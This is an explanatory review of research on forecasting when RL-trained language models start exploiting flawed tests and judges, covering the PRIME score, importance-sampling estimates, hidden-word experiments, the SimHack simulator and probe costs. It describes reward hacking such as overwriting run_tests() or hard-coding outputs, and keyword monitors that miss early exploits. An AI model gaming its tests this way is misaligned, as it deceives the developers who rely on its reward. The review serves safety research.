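For forecasting, Beigi and colleagues combined the answers to the direct questions into one number. The PRIME score is the share of the fixed exploits on which the policy's answers earned at least 4 on all three parts. They grouped 200 checkpoints from before the onset by this score and by the current exploit rate, then looked at the exploit rate 20 steps later:

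| PRIME score | Now under 5% | Now 5–15% | Now 15–30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Middle | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

A checkpoint that rarely exploited the tests but had a high PRIME score went on to exploit them more than one that already exploited them often but had a low score. A developer who looked only at current exploit rates would have worried about the wrong checkpoint.

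The score also gave some indication of how soon onset would come. Onset was more than 60 steps away at a score of about 0.15, within about 40 steps at 0.35, and within about 20 at 0.55. On average, the score passed 0.35 near step 124, which gave 40 steps of warning.

That is a useful margin for stopping a run, but the gold score had already begun to fall near step 100, so a developer with a complete set of tests would have seen signs of trouble earlier. The PRIME score is more useful when collecting gold scores at every checkpoint is impractical, though it requires known exploits to ask about.

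The forecast table controls for the current exploit rate but not for the training step. If every run starts exploiting at about the same step, later checkpoints will have both higher PRIME scores and less time left before exploitation, so the step number alone might forecast exploitation as well as PRIME scores do. The 200 checkpoints also provide less evidence than 200 independent ones would, because neighboring checkpoints of a run are nearly the same policy.

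Another doubt is that the questions reveal a lot. They describe a "limited proxy evaluator" and ask for a concrete mechanism by which the program could pass it despite failing the task, so a policy that simply got better at reviewing code would score higher. To see what keeps the score up, Beigi and colleagues trained copies of the policy from step 180 under different rewards. With random rewards, the score fell from 0.74 to about 0.15 within 70 steps. It stayed above 0.7 both when they closed all three loopholes and when they used the complete tests as the reward.

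A high PRIME score forecasts exploitation only if the tests being used can be exploited. In the run with the complete tests, the exploit rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, while the score remained near 0.73. The policy could still explain the exploits but had stopped using them. When the incomplete tests returned after 80 steps, the exploit rate passed 25% again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

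The questions could also indicate which loophole a policy will exploit next. In three further branches, Beigi and colleagues closed two of the loopholes and left one open. The open loophole came to account for 85% to 91% of all exploits, and the policy's answers about it improved 12 to 17 steps before the policy began exploiting it more. These policies were already exploiting the tests when the branches began, so this lead is weak evidence about a policy that has yet to find its first loophole.

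### Model size and family

Beigi and colleagues repeated the training with other models and the same number of steps. These are the values at the end of training:

| Policy | PRIME score | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.10 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.62 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 0.78 | 65% |
| OLMo, 7B base | 0.60 | 45–50% |
| Llama 3, 8B base | 0.65 | 45–50% |
| Llama 3, 8B Instruct | 0.82 | 48% |

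The 1.5-billion-parameter model did not develop a substantial PRIME score or much exploitation. This is some evidence that the score doesn't only track the training step, since this model trained for just as long. The result also shows that a small model can mislead developers about a larger one. A developer who used the 1.5B model as a probe for the 14B one would have seen almost no exploitation and concluded that the tests were safe.

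The model size at which exploitation appears depends on the loophole. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters exploited its judges with strings as simple as an opening brace, though only after fine-tuning had taught it to write them. Other exploits, such as returning an object that equals everything, take more programming skill.

The increase from 7B to 14B may be smaller than it looks. The score of 0.62 for the 7B model is also the figure given for the base version of Qwen, and the instruction-tuned version reached 0.74. The 14B model was instruction-tuned, so part of the difference may come from that tuning instead of size. (The paper also lists a 32-billion-parameter model, but its discussion of size covers only the three smaller ones.)

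Instruction tuning raised the score in all three families, but a higher score did not always mean more exploitation. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest score but exploited the tests less often than the other instruction-tuned models. Beigi and colleagues suggest that its safety training suppressed the behavior without removing the underlying ability. The same score, such as 0.8, can therefore indicate different levels of risk in different models.

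### Estimating the probability of a rare exploit

In April 2026, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, published an attempt to estimate the rates of rare exploits. It used coding problems from the group's own collection, which has 26 types of exploit. Each type has a test program that is vulnerable only to that exploit. Every problem contained a hint from which a model could work out the exploit.

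The experiment used two copies of GPT-OSS 20b, called the subject and the donor. EleutherAI fine-tuned the subject on some types of exploit and tested it on others. The donor only supplied the opening words of reasoning that might lead to an exploit. EleutherAI fine-tuned it on exploit solutions of the tested types, with no reasoning in the examples, and then let it reason before answering. The donor's reasoning tended towards exploits but still resembled what the subject might write.

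The researchers gave the subject the donor's first few words and let it finish. If $m$ such attempts at a problem start from the openings $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the estimated probability of an exploit is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}.$$

$E_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ ends in an exploit and 0 otherwise. $p(y_i)$ is the probability that the subject would write the opening by itself, and $q(y_i)$ is the probability that the donor would. An exploit from an opening that the donor writes a million times as often as the subject therefore counts as a millionth of an exploit. EleutherAI averaged the result over all problems of a type.

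This is importance sampling, an old method for rare events, which Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had tested on small language models. EleutherAI checked its estimates against direct sampling:

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Rate in direct samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 in a billion | 3 in 10,000 |
| 6 | 5 in 100,000 | 0.3% |
| 15 | 5 in 100 million | 0.45% |
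| 25 | 3 in 10,000 | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

Up to checkpoint 15, the estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. They also moved erratically, falling a thousandfold between checkpoints 6 and 15 while the true rate rose. At checkpoint 76, the estimated probability was above 100%.

### Why the estimate usually comes out too low

The formula gives the right answer on average over many repetitions, but usually not in a single experiment, because the average depends on openings that the donor almost never writes.

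Suppose a policy starts by reasoning about how to cheat in one of every 100 million responses, and these always end in an exploit. In all other responses it reasons in the ordinary way, and 3 in 10,000 of these end in an exploit. The donor almost always starts by reasoning about how to cheat and opens in the ordinary way only once in a million attempts, so practically all of 1,000 openings sampled from it are about cheating. Each leads to an exploit and gets a weight of one in 100 million. The estimated exploit rate is therefore one in 100 million, while the true rate is about 3 in 10,000, which is 30,000 times higher.

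The ordinary exploits do enter the formula, but only about one experiment in 3.3 million would include one. That exploit's weight would be about a million, which would raise the experiment's estimate to 1,000, or 100,000%. The estimates are correct on average, even though nearly all of them are far too low.

More samples would help only in impractically large numbers. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that under fairly general conditions the number needed is roughly $e^L$, where $L$ is the KL divergence of the policy's exploiting responses from the donor's responses. With far fewer samples, the estimate will very probably be too low. In the invented example, $L$ is about 22 nats, so the estimate would need more than 3 billion samples. Sampling directly from the policy would produce an exploit about once in 3,300 responses.

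Most of the early exploits by EleutherAI's subject model looked accidental, and only later ones looked deliberate. The researchers searched the reasoning behind exploits found by direct sampling for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". These words were absent from three of the four exploits at checkpoint 6, 62.5% of 56 at checkpoint 15, and 16.7% of 192 at checkpoint 44.

This fits the coding run of Beigi and colleagues, in which the policy at first treated exploits as correct solutions. It also means that a monitor that looks for talk of cheating would miss most of the first exploits, although it could still give warning before exploitation becomes common.

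Importance sampling can estimate low rates when the sampling model stays close to the one being studied. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used it in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* to estimate how often safety-trained models comply with harmful requests. They added a vector to the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then either mixed the altered model's predictions with the original's or switched back to the original after the first tokens. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

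If half of the openings in the invented example came from the policy itself, and $q$ included both sources, every weight would be at most two. The estimate would then need at most about twice as many samples as direct sampling. However, Angell and colleagues tested models that answer without written reasoning, so their success doesn't show that the method would find accidental exploits at the end of a long chain of thought.

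*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model, without using a second one. The method keeps shifting effort to unfinished responses that seem more likely to end in the rare event. If early exploits look like ordinary work until the last lines of code, it may have little basis for choosing those responses.

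### A forecast from unreliable estimates

EleutherAI then tested whether the change in the estimates could predict which types of exploit would emerge, even if the estimates themselves were wrong. It fitted a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used the slope as the forecast. A type counted as emerging if it appeared in more than 10% of the model's responses at any point in training.

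| Source of the forecast | AUC up to step 5 or 6 | AUC up to step 12 or 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Openings from the donor | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Openings from a fine-tuned model of another family | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Openings written by Claude | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Probability of example exploits, without reasoning | 0.50 | 0.45 |

AUC is the same measure as the AUROC in Lyu and colleagues' study. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.00 means that every emerging type had a steeper slope than every type that did not emerge. The donor's openings did best, probably because they were much more natural for the subject. At the first checkpoint, the subject was typically about 400,000 times as likely to write five opening words from the donor as five from Claude.

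The test was easy, as EleutherAI points out. All six positive cases came from the model trained on exploits. Of the ten negative cases, eight came from control training on other data, and only two were types that the exploit-trained model did not learn. Of the 60 pairs of a positive and a negative case, 48 therefore only require distinguishing a model trained on exploits from one that was not. A method that ordered those 48 correctly and the other 12 at random would average 54 out of 60, an AUC of 0.90. The perfect score at the later cutoff is somewhat better evidence, since a random ordering of the exploit-trained model's eight types would put the two negatives last only 1 time in 28.

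The study also used supervised fine-tuning in place of reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on example exploits raises their probability at every step, so an early upward trend is likely to continue, but reinforcement learning strengthens only the exploits that earn a reward, so an early rise could stall.

### How slowly exploitation emerged in real training

EleutherAI had first tried reinforcement learning. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes runs with Qwen 3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters on problems from the same collection. The researchers varied the settings, the mix of exploits and the number of attempts per problem. The models learned to exploit the tests very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the vulnerable and secure tests grew about five times more slowly than the reward.

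Even that growth overstated the problem, because many of the responses behind it were genuine attempts with bugs that the vulnerable tests failed to catch. A developer who extended the trend in the gap would have based a forecast of exploitation partly on those bugs.

The choice of model may explain some of the difficulty. After fine-tuning on one set of exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each succeeded on about 35% of a new set when prompted to look for them. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS exploited about 25% of the problems and Qwen fewer than 5%. EleutherAI therefore switched to GPT-OSS, which it used in the importance-sampling experiment.

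Other runs show that model family alone doesn't determine whether a model learns to exploit. *Steering RL Training* reports that Qwen3-4B exploited or tried to exploit its tests in only 0.09% of responses at the start, but was mostly exploiting them within about 80 to 100 steps of GRPO. Its single loophole was open on every problem, so an exploit found on one problem worked on all of them, while EleutherAI's exploits each worked on only a fraction of the problems. Results for GPT-OSS also varied. Both sizes failed to learn the three loopholes of Golechha and colleagues when the prompts contained no hints, even after training on documents that described the loopholes. In the more varied environments of Yudelson and Ivanov, the 120-billion-parameter version reliably learned to exploit without such documents.

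No one has yet reported whether EleutherAI's slopes would have distinguished these runs from each other. Distinguishing them would be a much harder test than the one the slopes passed.

### Level and trend

A developer can use an early signal as a level or as a trend. The level is how often the policy exploits the judge now, and a forecast based on exposure needs this number. At EleutherAI's first checkpoint, the estimated rate implies 0.003 exploits per million responses, while the measured rate implies about 290. EleutherAI therefore concludes that its estimates cannot certify a run as unlikely to produce exploitation.

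Estimating a trend requires less accuracy than estimating the exploit rate itself. If every estimate were too low by the same factor, that factor would cancel when the developer compared checkpoints. In this experiment, however, the factor shrank as training went on. Between checkpoints 1 and 44, the measured exploit rate rose about 230-fold, but the estimate rose 4-million-fold. The slope was therefore a very poor measure of how fast types were rising, though in an easy test it was a good sign of which ones were.

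The PRIME score differs from both because the forecast uses its current value, not its slope, even though that value doesn't estimate the exploit rate. The policy with a score of 0.73, for example, had an exploit rate of 3%. The score therefore has to be calibrated on runs that went on to exploit the tests, since only those could show that 0.35 meant about 40 steps of warning. Beigi and colleagues describe this threshold as fitting their trajectories, not as fixed beforehand. The result for Llama 3 8B Instruct suggests that a calibration from one model may not hold for another. A developer without a finished run for calibration could still watch whether the score rises, but Beigi and colleagues did not test its slope as a forecast.

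## Forecasting a large run from small ones with a simulator

A developer who needs finished runs to calibrate a forecast can save compute by training a smaller model. Deng and colleagues fit a simulator, SimHack, to complete runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and use it to predict the onset of reward exploitation in a 4-billion-parameter model. In their runs, a policy that exploited the reward more often before training could reach onset later, although earlier work had found the initial rate informative.

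### Does the initial rate predict onset?

The earlier work, *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), is a set of small experiments by Prime Intellect, a company that offers tools for reinforcement learning. The policy, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, wrote stories about an ancient forest, and a hidden part of the reward was for using one word that the prompt never mentioned. Each run used a different word, lasted 100 steps and had a batch size of 128.

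| Rewarded word | Share of responses before training | Steps until half of responses had it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 |

More common words took hold sooner. The results for "forgotten" and "midnight" both fit odds that double about every three steps. At that pace, the three rarest words would have reached half of all responses within 30 steps. They took much longer, probably because "Tuesday" initially appears in only about one response every five steps, so most steps have no example of it to reinforce. The shares of the rarest words are also uncertain. All the shares in the table are multiples of one in 640, so the last three are probably based on three, two and one appearances.

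Prime Intellect also found that the task affects the onset. In another experiment, the policy wrote about exercise under up to nine formal rules, such as using no commas, and a hidden reward favored responses containing the word "silver". The prompt and the hidden reward stayed the same while the scoring of the rules changed. When the policy had to satisfy every rule to score, which it almost never did, the word reached half of responses at step 38. It reached half at step 47 when only the easiest rule counted, which the policy always satisfied, and at step 77 when the score was the average over seven rules. In the first two cases, the task score hardly differed between responses, so the ones with the most reward were those that used the word.

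Deng and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on coding problems. The onset varied widely, even for a single policy, when they changed the order of the problems, the number of responses per problem or the learning rate.

The two results are compatible because Prime Intellect's first experiment changed only the rewarded word, while Deng and colleagues compared different policies and settings. The initial rate can rank exploits correctly within one setup, as exposure did for Lyu and colleagues, but still rank different setups incorrectly.

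Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, offer an explanation of how this can happen. Let $p$ be the share of responses that the reward program accepts, and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are exploits. Under an idealized version of training that follows the exact gradient of the reward, the log odds of $q$ change at the rate

$$p(1-p)\,(L + qB).$$

$B$ measures how differently a change in the model's parameters affects exploits and correct answers, and it is never negative. $L$, called leakage, is positive if the changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor exploits over correct answers. $L$ can also be negative, in which case learning the task holds back exploitation.

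Suppose two hypothetical policies have the same $p$ and $B = 1$. In the first, exploits make up 10% of accepted responses and $L = -0.08$, so the bracket is 0.02. In the second, they make up 2% and $L = 0.05$, so the bracket is 0.07. The second policy starts with a fifth of the exploits, but their log odds grow more than three times as fast. Samples from the starting policy show $q$ but give no direct information about $L$.

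The reward itself does not correct this. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves, under mild assumptions, that GRPO with accept-or-reject rewards makes success more likely than it is under the reference model. Success here means earning the reward, whether through a correct answer or an exploit.

### A flawed test in place of a judge

The reward in these experiments comes from a flawed coding test instead of a learned judge. The main environment has 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The prompt names the function that will evaluate the solution, run_tests(), but doesn't show its code. If the policy writes its own run_tests(), the training program runs that version too. A response earns 0.5 points if the code compiles and 3 more if it passes either the full tests or the policy's own.

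This makes forecasting easier in several ways. The test gives the same program the same result every time, so a working exploit always earns the reward and there is no false-positive rate to estimate. No response can earn more than 3.5 points, which rules out the rare, enormous errors that a learned reward model might make. The full tests provide a gold score for every response without human labels. Because there is one known loophole, SimHack only has to forecast when the policy will exploit it, not which flaw it will find. To apply the method to a language model judge, a developer would need to define a category for each kind of exploit and estimate how often the judge accepts it.

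The definition of an exploit is broad. It covers code that passes only the policy's own tests, but also failed attempts and correct solutions that come with a "harmful" run_tests(). A run_tests() is harmful if it accepts a trivial placeholder, rejects the reference solution or is strictly weaker than the full tests. Taken literally, the last condition would also flag a legitimate function that only repeats the examples from the problem. Onset is the point where half of all responses are exploits, so it could arrive while much of the code still works.

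A second environment, with 950 of the problems, accepts code even if it passes only the examples shown in the prompt. Code counts as an exploit here only if it passes every example and none of the other tests. Before training, wrong programs that happened to pass the examples were fairly common and clear cases of hard-coded outputs were much rarer, but hard-coding came to dominate. Unlike the unrelated errors in Zhang's runs, hard-coding works on every problem.

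### How the simulator works

SimHack builds on an idea from *Simfluence* (Guu, Webson and colleagues, 2023), which simulates how a language model's loss on a test example changes during training. In the simulator, each training example multiplies the loss by one learned number and then adds another. If one example halves the loss and a second subtracts 10, a loss of 100 ends at 40 in that order and at 45 in the reverse order. The simulator can therefore compare training orders without training the model again.

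SimHack tracks the probabilities of three kinds of response to each problem (correct, exploit and other) instead of a loss. A forecast works as follows:

1. The starting policy writes 1,024 responses to each problem, about a million in all, which give the starting probabilities.
2. For each simulated step, SimHack takes the problems scheduled for that step and draws at random how many responses to each are correct, exploits or other.
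3. It compares each response's reward with the rest of its group, as GRPO does.
4. It updates the probabilities for all problems, including those outside the batch.
5. It continues to the end of the planned run and records the onset. If exploits never reach half of the responses, the final step counts as the onset.
6. It repeats the whole simulation 100 times, which gives a distribution of onsets.

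The update in the fourth step works on log odds relative to the "other" category. If $\Delta$ is the change in a problem's log odds since the start, then

$$\Delta_{\text{new}} = \Delta + \rho\,(A\,\Delta + b).$$

The sampled responses determine $A$, which strengthens or weakens earlier changes, and $b$, which adds new ones. The factor $\rho$ follows the learning rate. The full version also smooths the updates over successive steps.

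For 992 problems, a complete table of how each behavior on each problem affects every other would have about 7.9 million entries. SimHack instead gives each behavior on each problem a few short lists of numbers that describe how strongly it influences others and how strongly others influence it. Deng and colleagues fit these numbers so that the simulated probabilities match the responses at each step of the finished runs.

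An invented example with two problems, P and Q, shows two steps of such a simulation. Each step trains on four responses to one problem. Correct answers and exploits earn 1 point, and other responses earn 0. To keep the example short, $\rho$ is 1 and there is no smoothing.

| | Correct on P | Exploit on P | Correct on Q | Exploit on Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
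| After step 1 | 52.8% | 13.1% | 4.9% | 7.5% |
| After step 2 | 45.3% | 25.4% | 4.4% | 15.5% |

Step 1 trains on P, and the random draw gives one correct answer, one exploit and two other responses. Each of the two rewarded responses has an advantage of 0.87, which the simulator divides by the group size to get a signal of 0.22. Suppose that in the finished runs, one unit of signal from an exploit added 2 to the log odds of exploiting either problem, and one unit from a correct answer to P added 1 to the log odds of solving P. Then the log odds of exploitation rise by 0.43 on both problems. Exploits of Q therefore become more common, even though the policy has not yet trained on Q. $A$ has no effect yet because $\Delta$ is still zero.

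Step 2 trains on Q and draws four samples, one of which is an exploit. The exploit has an advantage of 1.5 and produces a signal of 0.375, which adds 0.75 to the log odds of exploitation on both problems through $b$. If $A$ is 0.4 per unit of signal, it adds another 0.4 × 0.375 × 0.43, or about 0.06. Exploits are now more than twice as common on P as at the start, and three times as common on Q.

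At step 2, there was a 59% chance that all four responses to Q would fall into the "other" category, which would have made every advantage zero and changed nothing. This randomness makes the onset vary between simulations, and between real runs that differ only in their random seed, so SimHack forecasts a distribution of onsets instead of a single step.

### The test against real runs

For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same random order of problems, 16 responses per problem and the same learning rate. They then forecast the results of eight recipes (combinations of training settings) for the 4-billion-parameter model and trained it ten times with each. SimHack had samples taken from the larger model before training, but no data from its training runs.

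As a comparison, they used real runs as the forecast. They split the ten runs of a recipe at random into two halves, took the median onset of one half as a prediction for the other, and repeated this 100 times. The table gives the average relative error in the median onset:

| Recipe | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same order as the small model's runs | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Another random order | 13.3% | 16.9% |
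| Most exploited problems first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Most exploited problems last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 responses per problem | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 responses per problem | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Lower learning rate | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

SimHack also ranked the recipes by onset more accurately than the five real runs did, with a rank correlation of 0.85 against 0.67. Its average error was no larger for recipes with new orders or more responses than for the recipe that differed from the small model's runs only in model size.

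The two zeros in the table are suspicious. Most likely, the policy almost never reached the halfway mark at the lower learning rate, so the real and simulated onsets were both the final step. The forecast of no onset was still correct, but the zeros make both averages look better. Over the other seven recipes, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

SimHack did less well at predicting early onsets. A developer who wants to stop in time cares less about the median than about the step by which, say, a fifth of runs will have reached onset. Deng and colleagues scored forecasts of that step with a loss that penalizes a forecast that is too late four times as heavily as one that is too early. The average loss was 7.9% for SimHack and 8.3% for the five real runs. SimHack did better on four recipes and worse on three. For example, its loss of 14.4% with 32 responses per problem corresponds to a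 forecast about 18% too late or 72% too early.

### How a simulation can beat real runs

A simulator fitted to a smaller model can forecast a recipe better than five actual runs of that recipe because five runs are a small sample. If the recipe's onsets are normally distributed around step 100 with a standard deviation of 30 steps, the median of five runs has a standard deviation of about 16 steps. The median of the other five runs, which is being forecast, is just as noisy, so the two medians differ by 18 steps on average. A forecast of exactly 100 would miss the second median by only 13 steps on average. Even a simulator that always predicted step 110 would miss it by about 15 steps, which is still more accurate than using the five real runs.

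A simulator can keep its own random error small because 100 simulations take almost no computation. It also uses more of the information in each finished real run. Each of these runs has only one onset, but it gives SimHack tens of thousands of labeled responses, which show how exploitation spreads from one problem to another.

Some of SimHack's margin may still be luck. In the example, a forecaster who knew the true median would still have about 70% of the error of the five real runs, because the benchmark runs are noisy too. SimHack's average error was 48% of the real runs' error. Onsets that were far from normally distributed could explain an error that low, but with ten runs per recipe, chance is at least as plausible.

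The noise is a problem for anyone who compares training recipes. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that, given the variation it measured between seeds, a developer would need about 16 runs per recipe to detect a five-percentage-point difference between two recipes' scores, and about 99 runs per recipe to detect a two-point difference. A developer who runs each recipe once or twice and picks the one with the later onset may be picking the luckier seed.

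### Choosing a recipe

Deng and colleagues designed a set of problem orders by hand to delay exploitation, then used simulation to select four of them. The selected orders delayed onset by 96.6% on average, and their share of correct solutions without exploits, measured before onset, was 4.7% higher in relative terms. The four ordinary orders used for comparison were a random one, one with the easiest problems first, and two that put the most exploited problems first or last. Across all eight orders, the simulated and real onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79.

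The 96.6% is relative to the average of the four ordinary orders, at least one of which made exploitation start early, so the gain over a random order alone may be smaller. It is also unclear how much of the delay is due to SimHack, because the designs were already intended to delay exploitation and Deng and colleagues don't report real runs with the designs that did badly in simulation.

Putting the easiest problems first, a common choice in reinforcement learning, led to an earlier onset than many of the other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for late in training, when correct answers are rare and compete less with exploits. Two other results support this explanation. Lyu and colleagues found that an accepted exploit gets a larger advantage on hard problems, and in Prime Intellect's experiment the hidden word spread fastest when the policy could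 hardly score on the task.

More responses per problem could also bring the onset forward. An exploit that occurs in 1% of responses is absent from 85% of groups of 16 responses, but from only 53% of groups of 64. *F-GRPO* (2026), which studies how training can overlook rare correct answers, adds that larger groups more often contain both successes and failures, which GRPO needs to learn anything from the rewards. However, Deng and colleagues measure onset in steps, and a step with 64 responses per problem has four times as many responses as one with 16, so an onset at half the number of steps would still come after twice as many responses.

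The ten reference runs all used the same learning rate, so SimHack doesn't learn the effect of the learning rate from them. It assumes that the size of each update is proportional to the learning rate. The forecast for the lower rate was correct, but this is only a rough check of the assumption because exploitation probably never became dominant at that rate.

The fitted numbers can also identify problems whose exploits are especially likely to spread to other problems. On the highest-ranked of these in the second environment, the policy had written code that returned memorized answers for three specific inputs and zero otherwise. A developer could inspect or remove such problems before training. The reported runs test different orders of the problems, though, so they don't show how much removing these would help.

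### What the forecast depends on

SimHack requires the target run to have the same pool of problems and the same loophole as the finished runs. Its fitted numbers belong to individual problems, so it has none for a new problem. Similarly, a simulator fitted to runs with overwritten test functions contains no information about how quickly a policy would learn to flatter a judge. The table of errors covers only the first environment. For the second, Deng and colleagues compare simulated and real runs for a single target recipe.

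The method also requires a detector that can label every response in the finished runs. Training doesn't supply these labels. Moya and colleagues prove that no one can tell from a complete record of prompts, responses and verdicts whether any accepted responses are wrong, because the record would look the same if all of them were correct. For coding problems, the full tests provide the missing information. With a learned judge, the developer would need human labels or another gold score for many responses, and SimHack would not forecast exploits that the gold score missed.

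The starting exploit rate is difficult to estimate when exploits are rare. If the policy exploits a problem in one of every 2,000 responses, there is a 60% chance that 1,024 samples contain no exploit. SimHack then replaces the estimate of zero with a small positive number. If this happens on most problems, the forecast of when exploitation begins depends on the number chosen.

The results cover only two models, which come from one family and differ in size by less than a factor of seven. Both could carry out the exploit. For the larger model, SimHack changes the starting probabilities but keeps the rules for how exploitation spreads. The smallest model studied by Beigi and colleagues hardly exploited its tests, and finished runs of a model like that would give a simulator few exploits to learn from. A developer should therefore check that exploitation rises sharply in the small model's runs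 before relying on a forecast that it will start late, or not at all, in the large one.

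## What a probe costs and what a clean result rules out

SimHack can forecast many recipes from the same ten small runs, but a developer must first pay for those runs. A probe has up to four costs: generating responses, scoring them with the judge, obtaining gold labels and updating the policy's weights. Their total determines whether the probe costs less than the target run. The number of responses also limits what a developer can conclude if the probe finds no exploits.

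### The four parts of the cost

Best-of-n needs the most generation because it samples n responses for each prompt. Gao and colleagues went up to n = 60,000. Repeating that on only 100 prompts would take 6 million responses, compared with 76,800 for one training run by Lyu and colleagues.

The compute needed for a judge call depends on the kind of judge. A learned reward model reads the response once and outputs a number, which takes much less compute than writing the response. A prompted judge may write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In the exposure study, xVerify-0.5B-I was limited to 16 tokens per verdict, while two other judges could use 2,048, more than the 1,536 the policy had for its answer. Scoring with a judge that has the longer limit can take as much compute as generating the response.

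Only probes that train a policy need gradient updates. A short reinforcement learning run requires generation, judging and updates at every step, and each additional seed repeats all of that work.

Gold scores cost almost nothing when a program can check the answer. A gold reward model costs more, especially one much larger than the judge, like the 70-billion-parameter model of Aouad and colleagues. Human labels can cost more than everything else combined.

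### When people supply the gold labels

Gao and colleagues point out that estimating a preference rate accurately takes many labels, that the effects are small, and that fitting a curve requires measurements at many points.

Measuring a small preference takes many labels. Suppose people prefer the optimized policy's response to the starting policy's 52% of the time. The standard error of a preference rate from $k$ comparisons is about $0.5/\sqrt{k}$, so it takes 2,500 comparisons to put 52% two standard errors above an even split. A curve with five values of n needs 12,500 comparisons, or 625 hours of labeling at three minutes each. By comparison, the exposure study's 46 training runs took about 242 GPU hours in total.

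The subset formula from *WebGPT* saves generation but requires more labels, because it uses the gold score of every response in the batch. With 64 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, it needs 64,000 labels. Most of them have little effect on the estimate at larger n. At n = 16, the ten responses that the judge ranks highest carry 96% of the weight in the formula, and at n = 64 the top response carries all of it. Labeling only those ten for each prompt, plus two random responses to estimate the starting quality, would take 12,000 labels, but the estimates for very small n would be less precise.

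If automatic gold scores exist, people only need to check a sample of them. Lyu and colleagues tested their answer-checking program by hand on 200 responses. Beigi and colleagues had people check 600 of the scores that two language models had given to the policy's reasoning and answers.

### The published figures

The table lists what each method needs to produce one forecast or one set of curves. It doesn't include the much greater resources needed to test whether the method works.

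| Method | Responses generated | Scoring calls | Gold scores | Policy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ (Kim and colleagues) | 512,000 per policy | 512,000 per judge | Answer check | None |
| Exposure (Lyu and colleagues) | 4,000 per starting policy and problem pool | 6,594 per judge | None needed | None |
| SimHack (Deng and colleagues) | About 1 million from the target policy | None | Full coding tests | Ten small runs, about 133 A100 hours |
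| Best-of-n curves (Aouad and colleagues) | 1.05 million | 1.05 million per judge | 70B reward model | None |
| PRIME score (Beigi and colleagues) | 3 answers per fixed program and checkpoint | 6 per program and checkpoint | Complete coding tests | Target run up to the checkpoint |

GPU hours from different studies are hard to compare. The runs in the exposure study produced about 16,000 responses per GPU hour, while the 4-billion-parameter runs of Deng and colleagues produced about 1,000, but the two studies used different hardware and policies of different sizes. Comparing each probe with its own target run is more useful.

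The exposure forecast takes very little compute compared with a full run. It uses 4,000 samples, as many as a run generates in 16 of its 300 training steps. An average run took 4.8 hours on one GPU, so at the same pace the samples would take about 15 minutes. The judge audit adds 14 strings on 471 problems, and all the study's audits together took about 12 hours on a smaller GPU.

Nearly all of the 242 GPU hours went into testing the forecast. The main experiment took about 175 hours, pilot runs about 25, and the ten additional runs with their starting policies about 30. A developer who reuses the study's threshold and timing formula does not need to repeat these runs. However, the threshold and formula may not hold for a different policy or training algorithm, and recalibrating them would require finished runs.

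γ compares badly with its target run. Kim and colleagues ran PPO on 30,000 prompts for two epochs, which is about 60,000 responses if each prompt got one response per epoch. Measuring γ takes 8.5 times as many. All the judges can share one batch, so with nine or more judges the probe generates less than the PPO runs would. But each judge still has to score 512,000 responses instead of 60,000. For runs this short, a developer might as well run PPO, and γ only becomes attractive when the target run is much longer.

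The two simpler measurements that predicted PPO accuracy about as well as γ need far less computation. Best-of-64 needs 32,000 responses, a sixteenth as many, and the static audit with nine pairs per problem needs at most 3,000 scores per judge.

### When SimHack pays for itself

Deng and colleagues compare the cost of simulating $M$ recipes with the cost of one real run of each:

$$C_{\text{ref}} + C_{\text{init}} + M\,C_{\text{sim}} \quad\text{against}\quad M\,C_{\text{RL}}.$$

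The ten reference runs, $C_{\text{ref}}$, took about 133 A100 hours, and one run of the larger model, $C_{\text{RL}}$, takes about 49. Both figures come from averages over all the runs of each model in the dataset. Simulating a recipe, $C_{\text{sim}}$, takes almost no compute. Counting only the reference runs, SimHack therefore uses less compute than training every candidate recipe when there are at least three candidates (133/49 ≈ 2.7). The threshold rises to four if we include training the winning recipe afterwards, which a developer who trained every candidate would already have done.

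This leaves out the initial sampling, $C_{\text{init}}$, for which Deng and colleagues give no figure. Their appendix specifies 1,024 samples for each of the 992 problems, or 1,015,808 responses, and states that the main test followed these settings. An average run of the larger model lasted 193 steps with 256 responses each, or about 49,000 responses. The initial sampling therefore generates about as many responses as 21 runs, but involves no training.

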